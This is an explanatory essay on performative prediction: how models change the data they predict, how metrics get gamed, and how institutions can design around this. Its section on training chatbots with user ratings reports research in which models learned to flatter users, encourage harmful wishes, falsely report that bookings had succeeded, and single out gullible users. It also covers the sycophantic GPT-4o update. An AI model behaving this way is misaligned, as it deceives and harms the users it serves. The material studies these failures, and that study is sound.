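Farina and Perdomo proved that this works for every possible response. Take the models θ₁ to θ_T that a no-regret algorithm deployed, and use each of them equally often. The average error of this mixture exceeds that of the best single model on the mixture's own data by at most

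Regret(*T*)/*T*

on average over the random draws of data. The proof compares the mixture with any fixed model φ (phi) and splits the difference in their expected errors into two parts.

1. One part is the difference on the cases that the institution actually saw. By the definition of regret, this is at most Regret(*T*)/*T* per round.
2. The other part is luck, meaning the gap between the expected difference in each round and the difference on the case that happened to turn up. The algorithm chooses θ_t before anyone draws that case from the data that θ_t produces. Whatever happened earlier, the luck in each round is therefore zero on average, as in a fair bet.

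Neither step depends on how the data change with the model. Both still work if people respond abruptly, or change both their features and their outcomes, because a no-regret algorithm's guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. Perdomo's method for calibrated forecasts used the same idea, but it assumed that forecasts do not change people's features.

Retraining on all past data, a familiar algorithm, is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex. For a single forecast between 0 and 1 with squared error, its average regret after *T* rounds is at most (ln *T* + 1)/*T*, or about 0.001 after 10,000 rounds. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, another familiar algorithm, gradient descent with shrinking steps, has an average regret bound that falls in proportion to 1/√*T*. Like the 2020 theorem, these guarantees don't cover neural networks.

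Ten thousand rounds may be too many for an institution that releases a few models a year. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo give a faster method for convex losses, which repeatedly cuts away part of the range of possible models. The number of models it deploys is roughly proportional to *d* ln(1/δ), where *d* is the number of parameters and δ is the permitted error. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles the number of deployments, whereas the 1/√*T* guarantee would require 10,000 times as many. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, when high accuracy is required, no method can do much better in the worst case.

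The same paper shows that the institution can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model, if the conditions of the 2020 convergence theorem hold and εβ/γ is at most 1. This works even when the ratio is exactly 1, where plain retraining can fail. Averaging need not work when influence is stronger. In the school example, the average of 0.499 and 0.5 is a forecast of 0.4995, and every student who receives it graduates.

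A mixture works like a lottery for the people being judged, because each student receives and responds to a forecast from one model chosen at random. Two students with identical records can get different labels, and only one of them may get help. If a school has fewer tutoring places than students who need them, a lottery may be a fair way to choose. It is harder to defend for a loan or a cancer treatment, and a rejected applicant might reasonably ask for another draw. The guarantee covers only the average error over everybody, so the forecasts can still be inaccurate for a particular group.

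### Several predictors at once

When navigation apps send drivers onto the same roads, or banks lend to the same borrowers, the data each company collects depend on its rivals' models as well as its own. Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier result by Adhyyan Narang and colleagues (2023) that retraining converges if the squares of all the companies' ratios εβ/γ add up to less than 1. If every company has a ratio of 0.3, the guarantee covers at most eleven companies.

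Stable mixtures have no such limit. If every company uses a no-regret algorithm on its own data, the combinations of models they deploy in each round form a stable joint mixture. No company could lower its average error by switching to one fixed model while the others deployed the same models as before. To reproduce the mixture later, however, the companies would all have to draw the same round at the same time and deploy their models from it, and competitors might not be willing to coordinate this way.

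Competing predictors' models may never converge without a no-regret algorithm. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied predictors that all forecast the same outcome, such as hedge funds forecasting a price. Each forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, and after every round each predictor adjusts its model by an amount that depends on a fixed learning rate. Under some technical conditions, the models converge to a stable point if the learning rates are small enough given the predictors' combined influence.

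If the combined influence is large enough for a given learning rate, the models can become chaotic. Piliouras and Yu prove this for models with two features when all the predictors use the same learning rate. There are cycles of every length, as well as runs that never repeat. Two runs can repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart again.

In their simulation, a model divides a total weight of 1 between two features, and the stable division gives 0.7 to one of them. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a combined influence of 14, a model that starts at 0.2 moves to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96 and 0.34, and doesn't settle. Their formula implies that the stable point stops attracting nearby models once the combined influence passes about 8.5 at this learning rate. A lower learning rate raises that limit, but for any fixed rate, adding enough predictors will make the system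 chaotic again, and a single predictor with enough influence can do the same.

This is consistent with the theorem about mixtures. Methods like the one in the simulation are usually no-regret only if the learning rate shrinks over time, and Piliouras and Yu keep it fixed. Even a no-regret algorithm guarantees only that the mixture is stable, so the individual models may keep changing.

### People who remember earlier models

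The theory so far assumes that people respond only to the current model. But a listener's taste in music depends on years of recommendations, and a borrower who closed a credit card because of an old model can't easily undo it. In a version of the theory from 2022, Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj let the data move only part of the way towards each new response:

data in round *t* = (1 − α) × data in the previous round + α × D(θ_t)

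where α (alpha) is the share of the population that responds to the new model.

The weight can settle if people respond slowly. In the gaming example with κ at 9, it alternated for ever when everyone responded at once. Suppose instead that a new random half of the people responds to the new weight each year, while the rest game as much as before. If we ignore changes in the average amount of gaming, retraining on only the latest data then gives weights of 1, 0.18, 0.29, 0.39, 0.41 and 0.40.

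Farina and Perdomo also extend their guarantee to people whose responses depend in any way on the whole history of models. A no-regret algorithm then produces a stable sequence, meaning that no single model would have had a noticeably lower average error on the data that appeared over the whole period. This is weaker than reaching a resting point, since the data may keep changing. The comparison also uses only the data that actually appeared, and deploying a different model from the start could have produced different data.

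### Stable but harmful

A stable model can still be inaccurate or have bad effects. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce give no reason to doubt them. Farina and Perdomo point out that, in some worst-case examples, a stable solution has the highest performative risk. In one such case, calibrated forecasts of about 50 per cent kept an event as uncertain as a coin toss.

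A stable mixture can also have almost the lowest possible error and still be bad for people. In the school example, no forecast or mixture has an average squared error below 0.25, and the mixture of 0.499 and 0.5 has an error of 0.2505. Yet half the students drop out. If the school gave everyone a forecast of 0.499, they would all graduate, and the error would rise only to 0.251. But an analyst who retrained on the new data, in which every student graduated, would raise the forecast to 1, and the school would then stop the help that had worked.

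## Good scores obtained by changing the people who give them

A model can have a low error because it predicts people well or because it has made them easier to predict. In the example of the coin that responds to its forecast, overconfident forecasts made the coin more lopsided, which lowered the error. The same can happen with a video site or a chatbot, where the data come from people's clicks and ratings.

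### Two ways to lower the same error

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these effects by comparing a new model θ with the model φ that is already in use. They split performative risk as follows:

PR(θ) = Err(θ | φ) + [Err(θ | θ) − Err(θ | φ)]

Err(θ | φ) is the new model's error on present data, which the old model helped to produce. Lowering it is learning in the ordinary sense. The bracketed term is the change in the new model's error when its own deployment shifts the data. If this term is negative, steering the data has lowered the model's error. The equation holds for any pair of models because the two Err(θ | φ) terms cancel.

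Suppose a video site forecasts how likely each visitor is to click on a cooking video. Half the visitors click 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent. The old model can't distinguish the two groups, so it forecasts 50 per cent for everybody. One replacement uses viewing histories to separate the groups. Another forecasts 80 per cent for everybody. Because the site places videos with high forecasts most prominently, this second model puts cooking at the top of every visitor's page. After some weeks, the people who rarely watched it also click 80 per cent of the time.

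| Model | Error on present data | Change from moving the data | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model: 50% for everybody | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Learning: 80% or 20%, depending on the visitor | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Steering: 80% for everybody | 0.34 | −0.18 | 0.16 |

The steering model is the worst of the three on present data, but after deployment it does as well as the model that learned. The final error alone doesn't show whether the site has understood its visitors' tastes or changed them. The site could compare the error on stored data with the error after launch, since the new model can't affect stored data. A large gap would suggest steering, provided nothing else had changed in the meantime.

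Steering isn't always bad, and some of the visitors may be glad they discovered cooking. The error doesn't measure whether they are, because it is 0.16 in either case.

### How far a platform can move its users

*Performative Power* (2022) introduced a measure of how much a firm can steer its users. An action's effect is the amount by which it would change each user's behaviour, averaged over all users. The firm's performative power is the largest effect that any action open to it, such as a change to its ranking algorithm, would have. On the video site, half the visitors changed their chance of clicking by 60 percentage points and half didn't change, so the average is 30 points and the site's performative power is at least 0.3.

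A firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering the people it makes predictions about. Under suitable conditions, the model that best fits present data has a performative risk at most ξP above the lowest possible, where P is the firm's performative power and ξ (xi) depends on how sharply the loss changes with the data. A firm with no performative power can therefore reduce its risk only by learning from the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a small seller who has to accept the market price.

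In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and a firm gains more of it by personalising its predictions. Even with only two firms, competition reduces this power to zero if their services are perfect substitutes. Few real platforms have a perfect substitute, because users would lose their contacts or their history by switching.

Performative power is the largest effect of any action, so the measured effect of one action is a minimum for it. *Performative Power* applied this reasoning to earlier research on search advertising, in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first gained 0.0048 clicks per showing. Adverts in the second slot received about 0.023 clicks per showing, so the move raised clicks by 21 per cent.

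Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment on ordinary search results with a legal dispute in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion because Google had favoured its own price-comparison service, moving rivals down the results and showing its own in an eye-catching box. The case therefore depended partly on how much placement affects clicks.

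Outsiders can't change Google's algorithm, so the researchers wrote a browser extension called Powermeter that changed how search results were displayed, and 85 volunteers installed it. Whenever a volunteer searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds and picked an arrangement at random before showing the results. It left some pages unchanged, and on others it swapped two of the top three results, or hid the adverts and shopping boxes. A volunteer who repeated a search got the same arrangement, and nobody in an early trial seemed to notice the changes.

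The researchers ignored each volunteer's first four days, in case people behaved differently while still conscious of the study. Between September 2023 and January 2024 they collected 56,971 clicks and kept 45,625, nearly all on Google.

Google's top result received 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place and 24 per cent when the extension moved it down one position. When it moved down two positions, its share fell by 27 percentage points, well over half its clicks. Adverts and shopping boxes added to the effect. On searches where a shopping box normally appeared, these elements and a drop of one place together reduced the top result's clicks by 66 per cent. The researchers had personally approached the volunteers, who may therefore not be typical. However, the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in Britain.

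Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. A search engine that ranked results by clicks would therefore find support for almost any order it had already chosen. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that all these rankings are close to performatively stable. The clicks still carried information about relevance. When placed first, Google's usual top result received more clicks than the second or third result did when the extension put it there. Comparing results in the same position removes the advantage of position.

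The experiment shows that a search engine can redirect clicks within a single search. It didn't test whether people came to want different things.

### When users rate an AI system

Makers of chatbots often let users mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some use these ratings in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly rated answers more likely. This creates a loop:

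1. The chatbot answers a user.
2. The answer informs, reassures, annoys or persuades the user.
3. The user rates the answer, in a state of mind that the answer helped to create.
4. The developer trains the chatbot to give more answers like the highly rated ones.
5. The new version's answers affect the next users, whose ratings go into the next round of training.

Here the metric is the rating, the underlying quality is how well the answers serve the user, and the measured party is the chatbot. Its gaming ability is how far it can raise its ratings without serving anybody better.

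A flattering answer may earn a thumbs-up because the user already enjoyed praise. Training on that rating fits the model to what people reward without changing their tastes, although the rating becomes a worse guide to quality. An answer steers the user when it changes what they believe, want or do, and their rating then reflects that change. Many of the fears are about steering, but most of the evidence from real users is about catering to existing tastes.

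### When training takes up the chance to steer

AI researchers were studying such loops before chatbots became common. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out that a recommender can become more accurate by changing its users' interests or by driving away users who are hard to predict. They asked when a learning algorithm would do this.

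In Krueger and colleagues' simplest test, an algorithm repeatedly predicts two random numbers that are zero on average, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of the numbers makes the other less variable in the next round, so the algorithm can accept a larger error now in return for smaller errors later. Ordinary training, which corrects each prediction according to its own error, almost never led the algorithm to do this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of an algorithm and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. The algorithm then often accepted the larger error, even though its objective had not changed.

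Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. The researchers tried moving each copy of the recommender from one simulated site to another, so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in their simple tests but not on the news site. The experiment shows that a developer can accidentally lead a system to change its users by changing the training method, even if the goal stays the same. It doesn't measure how easily real readers change, because the shifting interests were built into the simulation.

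Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave the problem a general mathematical form. Researchers usually describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the situation changes and a fixed reward function gives a score, and the system should make the total score as large as possible. Carroll and colleagues let the score depend on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change. Over H steps the total is

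R(a₁ | s₁) + R(a₂ | s₂) + … + R(a_H | s_H)

where aₜ is the action at step *t* and sₜ is the person's state of mind at that step. A recommender that adds up clicks over time is roughly maximising this total, because each click reflects what the person liked at that moment.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes them and scores the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one +100. If leaving Bob alone scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories gives a total score of −100 over one step, zero over two, 100 over three and 800 over ten. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by converting him.

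The original Bob would object to all ten steps, while the converted Bob would approve of them. No course of action is best by both standards, so somebody has to decide which Bob's preferences to use. Always using his original preferences doesn't solve the problem, because if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system first learns his tastes, it will keep him believing in them, even if he might otherwise have changed his mind.

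Making the system short-sighted doesn't always help either. It would protect Bob, whose conversion benefits the system only at the third step. But a misleading headline gets a click at once and loses the site the reader's trust later, so a short-sighted system will use headlines that a far-sighted one may avoid. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

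"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible goals for a system that can change people and finds faults in all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, while others are so cautious that the system may do nothing in many cases. One of the cautious goals requires every possible version of the person to prefer the result to having no system at all. In the paper's example, a system could draw Bob into conspiracy theories, and this goal rules out everything except leaving him alone. Many people would accept that result. But the same numbers could also describe a good teacher and a reluctant pupil, and then leaving the pupil alone would be a mistake.

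Carroll and colleagues also liken the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences to judging everything by the person's final state of mind, since people rate an answer after reading it. In Bob's case, that goal favours conversion even when only a single step is considered. This analysis identifies the behaviour that would score best, but training may not find it.

### Experiments with simulated users

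Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a chatbot on user ratings would lead it to manipulate users into rating it highly, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its maker had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, trained the chatbot on those with especially good or bad ratings, and used the new version in the next round. They stopped when the ratings no longer rose.

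| Setting | What led to good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user made the harmful choice and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |
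| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The chatbot got only some of its good ratings by steering users. In the therapy setting, the simulated users already wanted to do something harmful, and in the political setting they already held their opinions, so the chatbot catered to them. In the advice setting, users were undecided and the chatbot changed what they did. Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic because the users had a good experience whenever they chose the harmful option.

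Not every user would reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users. One kind rewarded encouragement of harmful wishes and had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The others seemed independent and rated sensible advice highly. Even when only 2 per cent of users were of the gullible kind, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while treating everybody else appropriately. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say outright that these users were gullible.

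Average ratings are a poor way to find such behaviour. Suppose 60 per cent of users give a thumbs-up, and the rate is the same among the 2 per cent who are gullible. If a new version encourages the gullible users and all of them then give a thumbs-up, the overall rate rises to only 60.8 per cent. A developer would see a slight improvement but not its cause.

Standard tests were little better at detecting the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran published benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. Training on user ratings often left the scores unchanged, even when every user rewarded bad behaviour. When 2 per cent of users were gullible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

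The researchers also tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing examples of safe conduct into the training data. In the therapy setting, it hardly fell, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. The chatbot's benchmark scores still improved, so a developer who relied on them would have thought it safer than it was.

Filtering worked somewhat better. Another language model read the conversations and removed the harmful ones before training. This often reduced the bad behaviour, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from reporting bookings that hadn't happened. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This was harder for the filter to recognise as harmful, and would probably be harder for a user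 too.

When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Quite often it also showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their benefit.

These experiments show that an ordinary training method can find and exploit a weakness in how users rate answers, even when only a small group has it. They involved no real people, so they can't show how many real users would reward such answers. The training also optimised only one or two steps ahead. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. The experiments therefore didn't test the slow conversion that Carroll and colleagues describe.

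### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later OpenAI encountered a milder version of the problem in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On Thursday 24 April 2025 it began to release a new version of GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI was concerned enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

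OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, added that the update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

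The ratings were probably only part of the cause. The same update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and didn't report how the model would have behaved without the ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good. The company had also run an A/B test, a live trial that compares the responses of users given the new version with everyone else's, and the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test measured sycophancy specifically. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the user data and later called this "the wrong call".

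The A/B test was a weak check because it used much the same measure as the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, then used such ratings again to judge it, along with users' preferences between answers and how much they used the model. A school district would make the same mistake if it checked for score inflation by giving coached pupils another copy of the test they were coached for. The expert testers came closer to providing an independent measure, as the national assessment does for American state tests.

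The A/B test may also have been too short. OpenAI wrote that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if users tire of flattery, as readers tire of misleading headlines. But by the reasoning of Carroll and colleagues, a longer horizon could also reward a system for making its users easier to satisfy.

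The episode is good evidence that ratings can favour agreeable answers in a real product, and that a company can miss this when its usual measures look good. OpenAI does not claim in either of its accounts that the update had a lasting effect on anyone's beliefs, or that the model singled out vulnerable people. User feedback also helped expose the problem within three days.

### What studies of real people have found

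Training on users' reactions produces more of those reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to give answers predicted to receive a "Love" reaction. In a live test with randomly assigned users, a version trained moderately for this goal received 9.7 per cent more of these reactions than the original, and one trained more aggressively received 28 per cent more. The increases were greatest in emotional uses such as role-play, companionship and support with relationships. The training seemed mainly to alter the chatbot's personality. Training too hard for the reaction also made the more aggressively trained version end conversations unnecessarily.

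An increase in Love reactions might mean that people got better company or just more charm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, gives a reason for concern. It looked at conversations that might leave people less in control of their own beliefs, values or actions, and found that those with a moderate or severe potential for this had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The pattern was similar across subjects.

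The study reports this only as a correlation. Users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up may have been for some other part. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more independent-minded answer. People who seek emotional support may also give higher ratings whatever the chatbot does.

Experiments can settle that last point by assigning each person a chatbot. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes one by the psychologists Hall and Hart, in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One chatbot affirmed their views, one challenged them and one was a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more thoughtful replies. The default model had much the same effects as the affirming one.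 Ranking the chatbots by enjoyment would therefore have given a different order from ranking them by learning, although both measures reflect what people felt soon afterwards.

A larger study comes closer to showing a change in users. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published it in *Science* in March 2026, and *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises the results. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI system made participants more certain that they were in the right in a personal conflict and less willing to apologise or make up. Yet they trusted the flattering system more and were more inclined to use it again. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75 to 50 per cent.

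In this study, an answer affected people's judgement and improved their opinion of the system that gave it. A developer who trained the system on those opinions would be rewarding it for affecting people's judgement. But the study measured people after one conversation, so the effect may not last or grow.

Training on human feedback can also lead models to mislead paid raters. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and others in which this happened with factual and coding questions. Paid raters are harder to target than users because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

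Studies of real people give some support to most of the individual links in the loop. People often prefer agreeable answers, training on their reactions changes a chatbot's behaviour, and an answer can shift a person's judgement. There is much less evidence for the full loop. No study described here shows a released chatbot learning, over many conversations, to change its users' preferences so that they become easier to please. Selective manipulation of gullible users has so far appeared only when the users were simulated.

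### When ratings can still compare systems

Inflated ratings can still show which chatbot is better if flattery raises every chatbot's ratings by about the same amount, just as test scores can still rank pupils who all gain equally from coaching. The ratings mislead if a worse chatbot gains much more from flattery than a better one.

Chatbots seem to have much of their agreeableness in common. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers. By Lee's reading of the figures, people endorsed the behaviour somebody described in 39 per cent of cases, the models did so in about 88 per cent on average, and the most agreeable model did so in 94 per cent. The average model was therefore much closer to the most agreeable one than to people. But a few points could still decide a close contest, such as one on a public leaderboard, and the figures measure how often a model agrees, not how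 much its agreement raises its ratings.

Comparing successive versions of the same chatbot is riskier. If a developer trains the new version on user ratings but not the old one, the new version has had more opportunity to learn what pleases people. OpenAI faced this problem with its A/B test. A developer can trust the comparison more if both versions have trained on the ratings to a similar extent, or not at all.

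Ratings are also more reliable when users can soon check the answer. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula will find out whether it works, while someone who asks whether to end a friendship may never know if the advice was good. In the simulated bookings, the chatbot could gain from a false report because the user couldn't see that the tool had failed. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

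Developers often train a system on a reward model instead of real feedback. This second model predicts what people would like, and the system may exploit its mistakes. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods for a video recommender. In live tests, training on the reward model raised watch time by 0.54 per cent, and training on users' actual behaviour raised it by 0.61 per cent. The report argues that real behaviour is harder to exploit because it reflects what users prefer. But watch time rises both when a recommender finds better videos and when it makes people watch more than they would like, so these results can't show how much of either gain came from finding better videos.

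Even an accurate comparison of chatbots leaves out their effect on the people who rate them. If every chatbot made its users equally reluctant to apologise, the ratings could rank the chatbots correctly, but users would still have quarrels they might otherwise have ended.

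## Designing metrics that keep their information

A decision-maker who expects people to game a metric can rely on it less, predict the gaming and correct for it, or add measures that nobody has a reason to game. Sometimes they can also choose a metric that people can't easily raise without improving at what it measures. Each approach requires some knowledge of how people will respond, which is often hard to get.

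### Giving the metric less weight

When κ, which measures how far gaming can spread the scores, is 1, the self-consistent weight is 0.68. Frankel and Kartik show that it is better to deliberately choose a lower weight, here about 0.59. People then game less, R-squared rises from 0.68 to 0.74, and the average squared error falls from 0.318 to 0.289 of the variance in quality.

The error has two parts. One comes from information that gaming has destroyed, which no use of the metric can recover. The other comes from using a weight that doesn't fit the data. At a weight of 0.68, the first part is 0.318 and the second is zero. At 0.59, they are 0.258 and 0.031. A small cut from the best-fitting weight always reduces the error, because it reduces gaming and barely worsens the fit.

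If quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the error at weight β is (1 − β)² + κβ⁴, which is lowest when

2κβ³ + β = 1

This is the equation for the self-consistent weight with κ doubled. A decision-maker who accounts for the response should therefore act as if gaming added twice as much variance as it does.

| κ | Self-consistent weight | Error | Best weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.59 | 0.289 |
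| 4 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.42 | 0.461 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.596 | 0.33 | 0.556 |

The improvement is only 7 to 9 per cent in these cases, but it can be much larger if low-quality people are the best at gaming. In an extreme case that Frankel and Kartik describe, the self-consistent weight is hardly better than ignoring the metric, while the best weight is almost perfectly accurate.

Keeping the weight low is difficult because, once it is set to 0.59, a weight of 0.74 would fit the new data better. Raising the weight to 0.74 would cut the error to 0.258 for as long as people behaved as before. Once they responded, the error would rise to about 0.37, which is worse than at the start. An analyst who routinely retrains the model will make this mistake without noticing, so somebody has to forbid the refitting.

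Competition makes it harder to rely less on a metric. A bank that gives credit scores less weight loses out to its rivals, and borrowers still game their scores to impress the other banks. Frankel and Kartik expect university admissions to become less accurate as competition between universities increases, and suggest that a government might have to intervene.

### Publishing a score but not the data behind it

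*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2024) shows how an intermediary can remove the temptation to raise the weight. The intermediary sees several features of each person, combines them into a score and gives the decision-maker only the score.

Suppose a lender judges borrowers by the length of their credit history and by how little of their available credit they use. Nobody can game the length of their history, but it is a noisy measure of quality, with luck contributing as much variance as quality does. Credit use would reveal quality exactly if nobody gamed it, but borrowers can game it by spreading their spending over more cards, and κ for this feature is 9. If the lender sees both features, the loop settles at a weight of one third on each, with an error of 0.333.

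An intermediary could instead publish a score that gives history a weight of 0.40 and credit use 0.28. Borrowers then game their credit use less, and the error falls to 0.318. A lender who could see both features would now prefer to give history 0.29 and credit use 0.41, which would bring the gaming back. But the lender sees only the total and can't tell how much came from each feature. The score is also correct on average, so scaling it up or down would only make it less accurate.

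A lender who could commit to any weights would choose 0.36 and 0.27, for an error of 0.314, so the score achieves about four-fifths of the possible gain in this example. The gain is negligible in Ball's own running example, which has two equally noisy features, with gaming ability varying twice as much on one as on the other. Solving the equations for that case gives an error of about 0.377, which the score reduces by less than 0.001.

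The method needs at least two features, because with only one, the lender can recover that feature from any linear score. An intermediary therefore can't help in the example with a single metric and a κ of 1. Ball also proves that adding random noise to a linear score doesn't help.

The model assumes that borrowers know the scoring formula, so the formula does not have to be secret. The underlying data do have to stay hidden from the lender, because a lender who can also get the borrower's full credit record can undo the protection. Ball compares the scoring intermediary to FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, with about 90 per cent of the market.

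### When a steeper rule works better

The case for a lower weight depends on people gaming a little more whenever the reward rises a little. But some gaming is all-or-nothing. For example, a borrower either declares a debt or leaves it off the form. Suppose hiding the debt adds 20 points to a credit score. As with coaching for a test, the scores lose information if only half of borrowers do it, but if they all do, the lender can correct the scores by subtracting 20 points from everybody.

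Gamba and Hennesy's *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* studies a lender whose model sets each borrower's interest rate. Each borrower can raise one figure by a fixed amount, at a cost that differs from person to person. Weak borrowers gain most from doing so, because the interest rate falls fastest at the bottom of the scale. When the true figure predicts repayment only weakly, the lender does best with a rule that gives it less weight, which discourages gaming. When the true figure predicts repayment strongly, giving it more weight can be better, because nearly everyone then games it. If everyone does, lowering all predictions by the same amount makes the model as accurate as it would be without gaming.

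If even the most reluctant borrower would game under the original model, refitting the model once is enough to find this correction. However, every borrower then bears the burden of gaming, and the lender's predictions are no more accurate than they would have been with honest data. The method also assumes a limit on how burdensome gaming can be for any borrower. A borrower who refuses on principle to hide a debt will look 20 points worse than they are.

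Gamba and Hennesy also modeled costs that rise gradually with the amount of gaming, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. The model a committed lender would choose was then almost identical to the self-consistent one, so deliberately using a different weight gained very little. These results, which come from theory and numerical examples rather than real lenders, suggest that a lender should find out what form the gaming takes before changing the weight in either direction.

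### Predicting how people will respond

Lenders in Kenya and elsewhere use records of mobile phone use to estimate whether a customer will repay. Customers have noticed that lenders consider their behaviour. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that imitated such a lender and tested it in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. The app predicted participants' incomes from how they used their phones and rewarded them if the prediction was high. The researchers used people's responses to estimate how hard it was to change each behaviour. They then chose the weights that would predict most accurately after people had responded, instead of those that best fitted the original data.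 The resulting prediction rules performed substantially better than standard machine learning. According to the paper's 2023 version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, the rules stay stable even when people know exactly how they work.

Not all participants responded as the theory assumes. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that people who saw the weights tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts, while people who had only vague information about the rule often moved in the wrong direction. It also notes that, in the standard theory, stable models exist only if everyone responds perfectly strategically. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that it helps to estimate how people respond than that they respond as the usual model predicts. The experiment rewarded participants for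 seeming well off, whereas people might try harder if they needed a loan.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that researchers generally assume the decision-maker already knows what people want and how hard it is for them to change, rather than having to estimate them. A wrong estimate can substantially increase the error. Suppose the true κ is 4. An analyst who thinks it is 1 chooses a weight of 0.59 and gets an error of 0.65, compared with 0.50 for an analyst who refits until the weight is self-consistent. An analyst who thinks κ is 9 chooses 0.33 and gets an error of 0.49. In this example, overestimating gaming is much safer than underestimating it.

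### Withholding some predictions at random

When a prediction can change the outcome, an institution can measure the effect by withholding some predictions at random. Suppose a school district forecasts that each student in a group has a 70 per cent chance of graduating. It shows teachers the forecasts for a random half of these students and withholds the rest. If 70 per cent of the students with withheld forecasts graduate and 75 per cent of the others do, the model was accurate and showing its forecasts raised the graduation rate by five percentage points. If the district had shown every forecast, it would have seen only that 75 per cent graduated and might have concluded that the model was wrong.

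The district needs many students to measure an effect this small. If about 80 per cent graduate, the district needs roughly 3,100 students in each half to estimate the difference to within two percentage points. A smaller district could combine several years of data, as long as teachers responded to the forecasts in much the same way each year.

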